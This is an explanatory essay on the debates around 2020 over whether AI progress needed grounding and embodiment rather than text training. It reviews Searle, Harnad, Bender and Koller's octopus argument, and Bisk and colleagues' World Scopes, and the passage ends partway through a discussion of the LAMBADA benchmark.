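# Why Many Experts Around 2020 Expected Embodiment, Not Language, to Drive AI Progress

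## What grounding and embodiment mean, and how AI research stood in 2020

Around 2020, many AI researchers expected the next large advances to come from systems that perceive and act in a real or simulated world, rather than from systems that learn by reading. Some of them held that words mean nothing to a machine that has never encountered the things they refer to. Others thought that training on more text would soon stop producing gains. *A Survey of Embodied AI* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) said that a "paradigm shift" was already under way from "internet AI", which learns from images, videos and text collected online, to "embodied AI", which learns by interacting with its surroundings.

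The fastest progress came instead from language models, neural networks that learn by predicting the next piece of a text and pick up other abilities along the way. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), Ma and Narayanan take it as given that such models pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing and tries to tell the machine from a person. Robots moved more slowly. Roboticists interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026) would not call even stairs and doors a solved problem for humanoid robots. Several leading robot makers now start from language technology. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind among the companies that build robot controllers on top of models already trained on images and text.

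The claim that experts expected embodiment to drive AI progress should be tested against polls of researchers and records of where companies invested. The survey by Duan and colleagues is weak evidence for it, because they were surveying their own subfield and people seldom write surveys of subfields they think are in decline. The claim may be truer of some groups than of others.

### Learning from text and learning by acting

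When a language model is trained on the sentence "She filled the kettle to make a pot of tea," it receives the words up to "pot of" and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary (strictly, every word fragment). If it gives "tea" a probability of 0.2, the training program computes a penalty of about 1.6, the negative natural logarithm of 0.2. The program then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Next time "tea" might get 0.25, which lowers the penalty to about 1.4. Over billions of sentences, this process favours anything that improves the predictions, including grammar and facts such as that people boil water for tea. Nobody has to label the data, because the next word in the text is the right answer. A text-only model is a language model trained without images, sound or action.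 Scaling means enlarging the model, its data and its computing power while keeping the method much the same.

An agent can instead learn by acting in a simulated environment, a software world such as a virtual kitchen. At each step it receives the view from its own camera and picks a move, such as going forward, turning left, opening something or picking it up. Its designer sets a reward of 1 for getting the dirty mug into the sink and 0 for everything else. At first the agent acts mostly at random. When a series of moves happens to put the mug in the sink, the learning algorithm makes those moves slightly more likely in similar situations, and after a great many attempts the agent heads straight for the mug. This is called reinforcement learning. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) had already described its principle, that a reward signal should make the events that led up to it more probable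 and a punishment signal should make them less so.

Turing also saw that if a teacher can only reward and punish, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who learned a poem that way would be punished many times. The kitchen agent may take 500 steps to get one yes-or-no signal, while a language model gets a correction at every word of a 500-word page. Fast simulation partly makes up for this. Habitat-Sim, one of the simulators Duan and colleagues list, renders 10,000 frames a second on a single processor thread, but each frame still provides very little instruction.

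### Two words that come apart

Grounding is the connection between words or symbols and the things in the world that they are about. Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system perceives and acts. In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) described embodiment as "situated action taking" and included mazes on a screen and simulated houses as well as real rooms. Ma and Narayanan restrict the word to presence in physical space. Under their definition, much of the "embodied AI" of 2020 would not count as embodied.

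People often argue for grounding and embodiment together, but a system can have either without the other. A program that learns to match photographs to captions has some link between "dog" and the look of dogs, but it has no body. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (Incao, Mazzola and colleagues, 2024) argues that adding sensors and limbs to a language model is not enough to give it meaning. For someone who cannot read Aramaic, seeing the object an Aramaic word names helps only if the object is already familiar. Otherwise the object is one more unexplained symbol. On this account, the machine would also need coherent experience over time and a social life. By contrast, Ma and Narayanan think a program without a physical body could be grounded and intelligent if it worked on the internet with tools, a memory and feedback from the results of its actions.

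Specialists have not settled whether thinking needs a body. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) reports on a Santa Fe Institute workshop where the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa discussed patients on drugs that block signals from nerve to muscle. They cannot move, yet they stay conscious and their thinking is largely intact. Another participant added that people with locked-in syndrome have written whole books by blinking. These cases are good evidence that a mind can run without much of a working body, but they provide little evidence about whether one could form that way. As the second participant acknowledged, the locked-in patients had developed their abilities through earlier interaction with the world, which a text-only model has not had.

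### The older ideas behind the 2020 arguments

Turing ended the 1950 paper by asking where the builder of a thinking machine should start. He wrote that many people favoured a very abstract activity such as chess. Another option was to give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which approach was right and thought both should be tried.

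Turing's sense-organ route is a doubtful ancestor of embodied AI, because a few pages earlier he had dismissed the need for legs and eyes. His example was Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but got an education because she and her teacher could communicate in both directions by some means. He also suspected that the brain uses most of its storage for visual impressions. He estimated that a machine would need no more than a billion binary digits to hold its own in written conversation, at least against a blind man. That was half of what he thought the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained. The route that did best after 2020 was not one he listed. It has a machine with no senses, and at first no teacher, read a large part of what people have written.

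In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argues that running a program is not enough for a computer to understand language. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, which he does not know, and rules in English that tell him which Chinese characters to hand back when certain others come in. The rules identify characters only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the incoming papers stories and questions, and call what he returns answers. His answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same rules has nothing he lacks, so it does not understand either. One reply was that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors, so that he contained the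 entire system, and he would still know no Chinese. This does not persuade people who think a second understanding could be running inside the man without his noticing, and the argument has tended to stall there.

Searle's answer to what he called the robot reply matters more for the question of embodiment. Some researchers at Yale had argued that a computer would understand if it were inside a robot, with a television camera to see and arms and legs to act. Searle imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese characters he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands back drive the motors. He doesn't know this, and he is doing just what he did before. The Chinese room is therefore an argument that a body does not help a machine understand, although people often cite it in favour of giving machines bodies. It also gives no reason to expect text programs to perform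 badly, since Searle assumes from the start that they perform perfectly. In his view, a machine would need the causal powers of a brain to understand.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned the worry into something closer to an engineering problem. He asked how the symbols in a machine could have meaning for the machine itself, when all their meaning seems to come from the people who read them. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would be sent from one entry to another without ever finding out what any of them is about. Codebreakers do manage something like this with ancient scripts, but they can draw on a first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language this way, and he thought this case was closer to that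 of a machine that only manipulates symbols.

His solution was to connect a basic set of words to the senses. The system stores something like copies of what its sensors receive, learns which features reliably distinguish a horse, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. It does the same for "stripes". "Zebra" can then be defined in words, as a horse with stripes, and a system that has never seen a zebra could recognize one. So only the basic words need direct contact with the world, because the others can be defined from them.

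People who apply Harnad's paper to language models tend to overlook two details. First, he was criticizing AI built on explicit rules and symbols, and he did not count neural networks as symbol systems. He even proposed them as the mechanism that would tie names to sensory features. A language model is a neural network, so the dictionary argument applies to it only with the added premise that its inputs are still arbitrary tokens connected only to other tokens. The octopus argument of 2020, about a creature that learns a language by eavesdropping on it, supplies a version of that premise. Second, grounding in Harnad's scheme begins with perception, so a camera and someone to supply names would be a start.

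Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that research should start with perception and action and leave the elaborate reasoning that other laboratories worked on for later. In the 1980s and early 1990s he built mobile robots that kept no internal model of their surroundings. Simple layers of behaviour linked their sensors to their motors. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and another sent it towards places it could see. Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for this research, even for studying complete agents in real environments. He argued that an operating system or a database is also a real environment, and that experiments there take far less money and effort.

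The last of these ideas is Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec, also a roboticist, wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers at an adult level but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have had about a billion years to perfect seeing and moving, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and so, he supposed, not intrinsically hard.

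Moravec believed that reasoning works only because older sensory and motor knowledge supports it, which favours starting with the body. But his paradox also holds that abstract tasks are easier for machines than perception and movement, which suggests that progress in abstract tasks will come sooner. That is roughly what happened, though the paradox shouldn't be given much credit for it. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (not the Narayanan who wrote with Ma) objects that nobody has ever tested it. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they seem to confirm the paradox. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example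 of it until performance improved sharply around 2012.

### The field from 2018 to 2020

In 2018 Google researchers released BERT, a network trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. With a little further training for each task, it set new best results on eleven language tests and beat many systems that engineers had designed for a single task. OpenAI followed with the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, which had 1.5 billion and 175 billion parameters, and its researchers reported "scaling laws" by which prediction error fell smoothly as models grew. Reinforcement learning, which trains agents to act, had produced superhuman play at Go and chess by 2017, and in 2019 agents were beating top professionals at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. Researchers were also building more simulated homes. A survey by Duan and colleagues, which leaves out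 physical robots, compares nine simulators from 2016 to 2020, five of them from the last two years. They include AI2-THOR with 120 rooms, VirtualHome with six apartments, and ThreeDWorld, whose physics extends to cloth and fluids. Agents in these simulators explored, found their way to a place or an object, and answered questions about what they found. In 2020, agents trained to act had beaten top players at several games, while language models wrote fluently but made silly mistakes, so betting on acting seemed reasonable.

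### Three claims inside one expectation

The view that text would not take AI far combines three claims. The *meaning claim* is that a system trained on text alone cannot, in principle, learn what words mean. The *plateau claim* is a forecast that the gains from training on ever more text would soon shrink. The *priority claim* is a forecast that the next large advances would come from agents that perceive and act.

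Searle's Chinese room shows how the claim about meaning could be true even if both forecasts are wrong. The man in the room gives perfect answers in Chinese without understanding them, and a robot body would not change that. If language models are like him, they can keep improving for decades, and stay ahead of every robot, without understanding any of the words they use.

The plateau claim could also be true on its own. Even if text is enough, in principle, to teach meaning, progress from reading would slow if good text ran out or if each tenfold increase in size brought a smaller gain than the last. The next advance might then come from a better learning algorithm, or from practice on mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, and neither needs eyes or hands.

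For the priority claim to be true on its own, language models would have to keep improving and use words meaningfully, while robots improved even faster for reasons unrelated to language. Better hardware is one such reason. Quanta Magazine reports that legged robots began to shift in 2016 from heavy hydraulics to small electric motors that sense the forces on them, which made the robots far nimbler. A few more changes like this, arriving together, could have made robotics the leading area of AI progress in the 2020s, however chatbots developed.

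Testing each claim also takes different evidence. Test scores can refute the plateau claim if the forecaster has said how soon and how much gains will slow. The priority claim requires a comparison between fields and some agreement on what counts as a large advance. Scores are relevant to the meaning claim only for someone who thinks performance shows understanding, as Harnad largely did and Searle did not. Bisk and colleagues made all three claims, which are easy to connect, within a few pages of one paper. If a model trained on text is missing the meaning of words, one would expect its gains to slow, and one would look to perception and action for what is missing. Each step is a guess about how machines learn, and each can be wrong even if the one before it is right.

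## The octopus argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

The best-known version of the claim that text alone cannot teach meaning appeared in July 2020. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning" (Bender and Koller, 2020). They objected to colleagues who wrote that BERT "understands" how sentences relate, and to journalists who repeated it. Their paper won a prize at the conference where they presented it, and people argued about it there and on Twitter.

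### Form, meaning and intent

Bender and Koller use *form* for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. A speaker also has a *communicative intent*, which concerns something outside language that they want to convey or bring about. Someone who says "Open the window!" has a particular window in mind. The intent can also concern something abstract, such as a bank account, or a world the speaker imagines. *Meaning* is the relation between forms and intents, written M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of possible intents. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if people can use e to evoke i, and to understand e is to work out i from it.

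Expressions also have a conventional meaning, which stays the same wherever they are used. The paper treats this as a second relation, C, between expressions and conventional meanings. A listener recovers the conventional meaning and then works out the intent from the situation and from guesses about the speaker. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener knows by convention that "Napoleon" refers to a French emperor, but has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat.

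According to the argument, a language model is trained only on expressions, never on intents or conventional meanings. It therefore cannot learn M, which pairs expressions with intents, or C, which pairs expressions with conventional meanings. More text would not help, because it only adds expressions.

The argument applies only to models trained on form alone. It does not cover a model that also learns from captioned photographs. "Climbing towards NLU" acknowledges that it also does not cover a model trained on reading tests where someone has marked whether one sentence follows from another, since those marks carry information about meaning.

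### The octopus and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. It has never seen any of the things the messages are about. The octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

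The octopus handles small talk well, since A and B chat mostly to keep each other company and its replies only need to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how B got on with it and what could be better. The octopus can't build the catapult because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But the message resembles earlier ones about mangoes and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she assumes that the sender means something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs B for a way to turn them into a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to send, and A would realize that it isn't B if she survived the attack.

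Unlike Searle's man in the Chinese room, the octopus is found out. Bender and Koller argued that because people talk about the world they live in, replying sensibly requires connecting words to that world. How to make that connection is Harnad's symbol grounding problem. They concluded that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test".

That step is the weakest in the paper. The octopus could not pick a coconut out of a pile of fruit, but A asks only for written advice. Good advice about a catapult depends on facts such as how heavy coconuts are and how far rope stretches, which people write about. If A and B never mentioned these facts, the octopus cannot give good advice, but a model that has read much of the internet is better placed to.

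Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that the octopus could succeed with enough text. They answered that people constantly think of new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. But that is true only if the octopus learns by rote. A child who can add has learned rules instead of memorising every sum. The dispute is over whether a learner could find similar rules for bears and catapults in text alone, and the story doesn't settle it.

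The paper also cited evidence from child development. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German. Toddlers learn a word when they and an adult are paying attention to the same thing and both know it. These findings are good evidence about children, but poor support for giving machines cameras, since television has pictures and the children still did not learn from it. We can also infer little from them about a learner that reads more text than a person could in many lifetimes.

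### Code that nobody runs

Bender and Koller then chose an example where people are less likely to disagree about what meaning is. The meaning of a program in Java, a common programming language, is the function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagined a language model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a huge public store of code, without ever seeing a program run, and then asked what a new program will output. They admitted that this test is ridiculous and said that was the point, because, they argued, the text of a program includes no information on how to execute it.

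Colleagues had already pointed out a weakness in this argument. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check other code, and a unit test may contain a line stating that f(3) should equal 9. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could get the meaning of Java from such lines, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, which would amount to partial grounding. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, a long account of the debate, Julian Michael (2020) replied, more convincingly, that the learner may need very little equipment. A model that has to predict what comes after "f(3) equals" does best by working out f(3), so running the program becomes part of predicting the text.

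*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) treats the dispute mathematically. Its learner can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, as if it had an unlimited supply of ideal unit tests. It must then store a representation of each expression that lets it determine, without further checks, which expressions are equal in any context. A language is *strongly transparent* if every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as 2+6 does in arithmetic. The learner succeeds on such languages. For each expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stores the position of the first one that equals the expression, so two expressions are equal exactly when their stored positions match.

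In most languages, values depend on context. The value of x in a program is whatever the program last set it to, and "she" refers to whoever the speaker has in mind. To show how this can mislead a learner, Merrill and colleagues built a family of small languages, each with a hidden number M, which may be infinite, and a function that returns whether a number n is less than M. The learner has to work out which n make the function true. Suppose it asks about 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and gets a yes each time. M could still be either 1,000,001 or infinite. However many questions the learner asks before settling on an answer, that answer will be wrong for some M it has not ruled out.

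The theorem supports the octopus argument less than it seems to. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they think a similar limit likely holds there. Their definition of success allows no mistakes for any n, however large. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. A learner that could run the programs would face the same problem, since each run also shows only whether one particular n is less than M. The obstacle is that observations are finite, so it would stop a robot as well as a system that only reads text.

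### GPT-2 in the octopus's place

In the paper's appendix, Bender and Koller tested a real model in place of the octopus. In December 2019 they typed A's plea into GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" They then gave it more context by writing the opening of a story, in which a man named Robinson, chased by a bear and holding only sticks, asks a survivalist what to do. A version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters continued the story five times. In one continuation, the survivalist told Robinson to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Others suggested placing the sticks over his head, or strapping them to his chest and running away. Bender and Koller did not cherry-pick the five continuations they printed. They concluded that the model had learned which words tend to appear with "bear" and "sticks" but not what any of those words meant.

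They also gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and in one case gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model that has only learned to predict text.

Michael objected that GPT-2 had never trained for this. The octopus was tested on imitating B, which it had practised, but GPT-2 had practised continuing web pages, which are full of people saying silly things. One of the wrong sums led into a conversation with Elsa and Olaf from *Frozen*, so GPT-2 may have been writing fan fiction, in which a character may well be bad at arithmetic. The failures are therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 lacked understanding, though nothing here suggests that it had any.

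Michael reports that in 2020 the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the paper's prompts on GPT-3, which got the sums right and, after some reworking of the prompt, gave reasonable advice about the bear. Michael did not count the bear advice as a success, because Branwen had to coax the model and it was probably recalling published advice on wildlife. But GPT-3 was a pure language model in the paper's sense, so its correct sums contradicted the paper's remark about "any pure LM" the same year the paper appeared. Bender and Koller could still say that pages of worked sums do for arithmetic what unit tests do for Java, but that concedes a good deal, because the internet has something similar for most subjects.

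Two years later, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) cited a language model that solved complex quantitative problems in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. Ma and Narayanan rely on a Turing test result from a 2025 study by Jones and Bergen, and the octopus's inventors described its deception as a weak form of that test. But the models that pass are chatbots, which were also trained on people's ratings of their answers, so a defender of the octopus argument can fairly say that they learned from more than form.

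### A claim about meaning that people read as a forecast

Bender and Koller described progress on language tasks as rapid and allowed that large models might become important components of a system that really understands language. They did not forecast that language models would stop improving, or that the next advances would come from robots. For grounding, they suggested photographs, dialogues with a record of whether each one succeeded, and data on where people look. They also hinted at doubts about the whole approach. Their field had moved from hand-written grammars to statistical methods to neural networks, and each generation had felt it was making steady progress, but the earlier methods had turned out to have serious shortcomings. They added that only hindsight can definitely tell whether researchers have chosen the right approach.

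Bender and Koller came closest to naming a result that would count against their argument when they discussed models that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to learn from. They wrote that if such models became as accurate as models trained on translated sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that accurate translation might not require understanding, which makes their claim hard to refute with test scores.

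Readers took it as a forecast anyway, and Koller encouraged them. In the conference's online chat, which Michael quotes, Monojit Choudhury summarised the claim as being that systems working only with forms will never become indistinguishable from ones that understand meaning. Koller agreed, and added that unrestricted communication would "eventually expose" the learner. But Bender wrote in the same chat that the story was there to show what the octopus's input lacked, and that whether it could fool A was not really the point. As Michael noticed, the testable version is a weak claim, because no number of passed tests can refute a prediction that the model will eventually fail some test.

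The reading of the octopus paper as a forecast soon spread beyond the conference. Merrill and colleagues asked in their subtitle what future language models will understand. A few months later, in a chapter of the report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues asked whether the incoherence of current systems was a sign of inherent limits, and judged that scepticism about future ones "may be premature". *You Are Not a Parrot*, a New York magazine profile of Bender written after ChatGPT became famous, introduced the octopus paper with the words "I-told-you-so" and described it as showing what such models can and cannot do. The paper is partly to blame for this reading, because an argument only about the word "meaning" did not need the bear example.

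### Meaning from the relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to. "Justice" and "wit" refer to nothing one could point at, and "aphid-sized accordion" is easy to understand although no such thing exists. In their best example, a country could issue postage stamps made of clear glass or larger than a house, and people would still recognise them as stamps, because a stamp is, roughly, whatever one pays for and attaches to a letter so that someone will deliver it. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies mostly in its connections to payment, letters and delivery. Text is full of such connections, and people wrote it with those concepts in mind, so a good enough learner could work back from the text to the concepts, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from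 the movements of the moon.

This reply to the octopus argument only partly succeeds. Bender and Koller define meaning by intents, which can be about abstract or imaginary things, so the examples of justice and the accordion don't count against their view. They had already said that a structure of relations within language is not meaning, because it doesn't connect to anything outside language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a related difficulty for theories of this kind. Even if the meaning of "cat" lies in the inferences people draw with the word, some of those inferences start from seeing a cat and others lead to action.

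The reply is stronger on the bear example. A model that has learned how bears, sticks, noise and fear are related can give advice about bears, whether or not anyone calls that meaning. Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, and compare the octopus to people who don't know that water is H2O.

In Michael's sequel to the story, the octopus has worked out where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but has no idea what "light" or "warm" is. It then follows the cable ashore, where A shows it examples of things that are light, dark, warm and so on. It can now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has ever shown it anything lavender, so it seems wrong to say that it learned the word entirely on the beach. Harnad's zebra works the same way. Bender accepted in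 the chat that a "toe hold" plus the structure of language could in principle get a learner "a long ways". The remaining disagreement was about the size of the toehold, which is better measured by experiments than by thought experiments.

### Words that refer without contact

Another reply accepts that words must refer to things but denies that the speaker needs any contact with those things. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen give the example of Lucy, who picks up the mathematician Peano's name from people around her and whose only belief about him is false. When she says "Peano" she still refers to him, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. Most people refer to historical figures and distant galaxies in the same way. A language model also gets its words from a community that uses them to refer, so its words may refer too.

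*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) answers that Lucy intends to use the name "Peano" to refer to the same person as the speaker she heard it from did, and that a language model does not. The account of names behind the example requires this intention of anyone who learns a name, and Lucy can have it while knowing nothing about Peano. If a language model has no intentions, it cannot pick up the name's reference in this way.

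In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a language model's training history can connect its internal states to the world. They separate five things that people call grounding and argue that the one at issue is the connection between an internal state and what it is about. Many theories of how brain states get this connection appeal to causal history. Roughly, a state represents water if it responds to water and the animal has kept it for that reason. Developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the training makes the better-rated kind more likely. If raters prefer true answers, the internal states behind those answers persist because of how they fit the world. A text-only model could meet this condition, while a model also trained on images could fail it. They conclude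 that a machine's words can be about the world without its having eyes or a body, and that eyes and a body would not guarantee it, but they do not claim that any model understands anything.

Their reply depends on raters who know and care what is true, and raters sometimes reward what merely sounds right. It also conflicts with the octopus paper less than it seems to. Bender and Koller allowed that a learner could get meaning from form plus some further signal about what people intend, and a rating is arguably such a signal. Most chatbots have been trained with such ratings, so even if the original argument is sound, it may not apply to them.

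### What remained in dispute in 2026

Defenders of the octopus argument can concede that the octopus might give a useful answer about the bear and still hold that text alone cannot teach meaning. On their view, a fluent answer makes sense only because the reader supplies the sense. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes what a sentence means in a language from what a speaker means by it. "The bear is behind you" means something in English whoever or whatever produces it, but the sceptics care most about whether anyone meant it as a warning. Schlangen (2023), in *On General Language Understanding*, adds that someone who says they have understood takes on a commitment, and others can demand reasons and hold them to it. Schlangen doubts that such commitment is ever possible without people, and suggests that language models may be able to *model* language understanding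 without understanding language.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language technology researchers were about evenly divided in a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues on whether a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. According to the same work, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argues that thought experiments alone will not settle the question and proposes examining models' internal representations.

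Ma and Narayanan (January 2026) agree with the octopus paper that symbols get their meaning from something outside themselves. But they think prediction needs no grounding, and they treat the success of language models as proof that the statistics of a vast amount of text are enough to imitate human language. They therefore keep the paper's claim about meaning but drop its prediction that a machine trained only on text would be exposed when someone asked it for help with a bear.

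Researchers were still running experiments on the argument in September 2026. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) takes its title from the phrase Bender and others used in 2021 for systems that string words together without meaning anything. It presents results from tasks resembling invented languages as evidence that models form abstractions by way of meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* holds that words need an intention behind them, and anyone who agrees has little reason to change their mind because of these results.

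## "Experience Grounds Language" and the forecast that text training was levelling off

In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk and colleagues made the forecast that readers mistakenly saw in Bender and Koller's argument about the word "meaning". The paper circulated as a draft in April 2020 and appeared that November at EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology. One of its twelve authors was Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, so this was criticism from inside the field. Bisk and colleagues praised language models for results that few people could have predicted. But they thought that training on ever more text was reaching diminishing returns, and that a machine would need other signals, such as sight, to learn the rest of what words mean.

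### The five World Scopes

Bisk and colleagues sorted language research into five levels, called World Scopes, according to what a system learns from. Corpus is a fixed collection of text, such as the Penn Treebank, whose sentences linguists had annotated. Internet covers text from the whole web and, at the extreme, everything people have ever written. Perception adds sights, sounds and touch, Embodiment adds actions and their consequences, and Social adds other people. They labelled Corpus "our past" and Internet "our present".

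To stop researchers from claiming a higher level too easily, "Experience Grounds Language" sets a condition for each of its last three levels. A system does not belong to Perception if it could succeed at its task without perceiving anything. It does not belong to Embodiment if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences. It does not belong to Social unless it has to cooperate with a person to reach its goals. The matching slogans are that nobody can learn language from the radio, from a television, or alone.

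The condition for Perception is useful. A program that answers "What colour is the banana?" with "yellow", whatever the photograph shows, has only learned something about English. Researchers who add pictures to a language task sometimes find that a system can do the task without using them.

The condition for Embodiment rules out any agent whose possible actions could be listed. An agent in a simulated kitchen usually picks each move from a short menu, so it fails. Bisk and colleagues accepted that even complex simulators have this limit, which puts most of the embodied AI of 2020 outside the level named after it. The condition is also hard to reconcile with their own account of embodiment, which includes agents in mazes on a screen. Only robots in real rooms clearly qualify, and language research with them was mostly limited to small grammars or scripted replies.

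### Oranges, baseballs and plates

"Experience Grounds Language" illustrated the levels by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. From a corpus alone, a system would learn little more than that all three can be held. From the internet it might also learn that oranges and baseballs roll, but probably not how their surfaces feel or how hard one has to press to dent them. Video would help, but people in videos treat baseballs much more roughly than oranges, so the system could easily misjudge the force. Handling all three would teach it that the answer depends on the purpose. An orange and a baseball have a similar weight and texture, so one can hold them the same way, while an orange and a banana both have peel and are good to eat.

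Other examples in the paper concern a compact parking space, a car and a tunnel, and whether to use a ceramic or a paper plate as a frisbee. Another is a riddle about an instrument that you wear like a guitar but play like a piano.

One could test a language model on any of these, although Bisk and colleagues attached no scores to them. As tests of the limits of text, they are weak because the answers are easy to write down. The paper's paragraph on how oranges resemble baseballs and bananas is itself text, so any model trained on it gets the lesson without touching an orange. The answer to the riddle is a keytar, which a dictionary would define roughly as "a keyboard worn like a guitar".

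The closest thing to a proper test is PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks that Bisk and another group of colleagues published in 2020. Each question offers two ways of doing something, and the system has to pick the one that would work. *Experience Grounds Language* called it "misdirected" to gather knowledge of such tasks from ever more written manuals without connecting at least some of the words to things.

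GPT-3, trained only on text, scored 82.8% on PIQA, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced it. A model given extra training for the task had set the previous record, 79.4%. People still scored more than ten points higher than GPT-3. OpenAI marked GPT-3's score with an asterisk because 29% of the questions overlapped with web pages in the training data, and the model scored three points lower on the rest. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop despite having much less capacity to memorise, so the overlapping questions may have been easier.

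Larger models did only slightly better. Without examples in the prompt, going from 2.7 billion to 13 billion parameters added 2.9 points, and going from 13 billion to 175 billion added 2.5. OpenAI's researchers also noticed informally that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. On this evidence, the sceptics were wrong about how capable text-only models were in 2020, but they had a fair case that the models were improving slowly at physical questions. Scores from today's leading models can't show how far text alone would have gone, because those models also learn from images.

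### What children need

Bisk and colleagues based the slogan about the radio on research with children. They cited "strong evidence" that children need sensory input as well as speech to learn a language, including a 1981 study by Sachs and others of hearing children whose parents were deaf. For the slogan about television, they pointed out that infants sort the world into categories before they have words for them, and that young children have trouble applying what they learn from books and iPads to solid objects. In the April draft, they warned that this "may prove insurmountable" for anyone hoping to design a learner that can do without a three-dimensional world, which they softened to "may prove difficult" in the published version.

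The softer wording fits the evidence better. A child who learns something on an iPad but fails with the real toy has trouble transferring what they learned to a physical object. A model that answers questions in writing never has to do that, though a robot under its control would.

Children do show that a learner with experience of the world needs less language. GPT-3 read far more text than a person sees in a lifetime, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists this among its limitations and suggests that contact with the physical world might help. But a learner without that contact could still make a lot of progress by reading more, as long as the text exists and somebody pays for the computing. To rule this out, Bisk and colleagues needed a separate argument that reading more would stop working, which they based on a test called LAMBADA.

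### A test made from novels

LAMBADA consists of short passages from novels with the last word removed. Its makers chose passages where human readers needed the earlier sentences to guess the word. *Entity Tracking Improves Cloze-style Reading Comprehension* (Hoang, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) reprints one in which Julie is driving and says "I'm sorry, Marsh" to a friend. Someone replies "Don't be" and then "Don't apologize for me", and the missing word that follows is "Julie". To guess it, a reader has to work out that Amy, a teenager Julie has helped to bring up, is speaking and so cannot be the person addressed.

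When the test came out, every language model did very badly on it. Guessing a name from the passage gave the right answer about 7% of the time. *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016) predicted that minor changes would not bring the models to human level. Two years later, Hoang and colleagues reached 59.23% with a system designed to keep track of characters and limited to answering with words from the passage.

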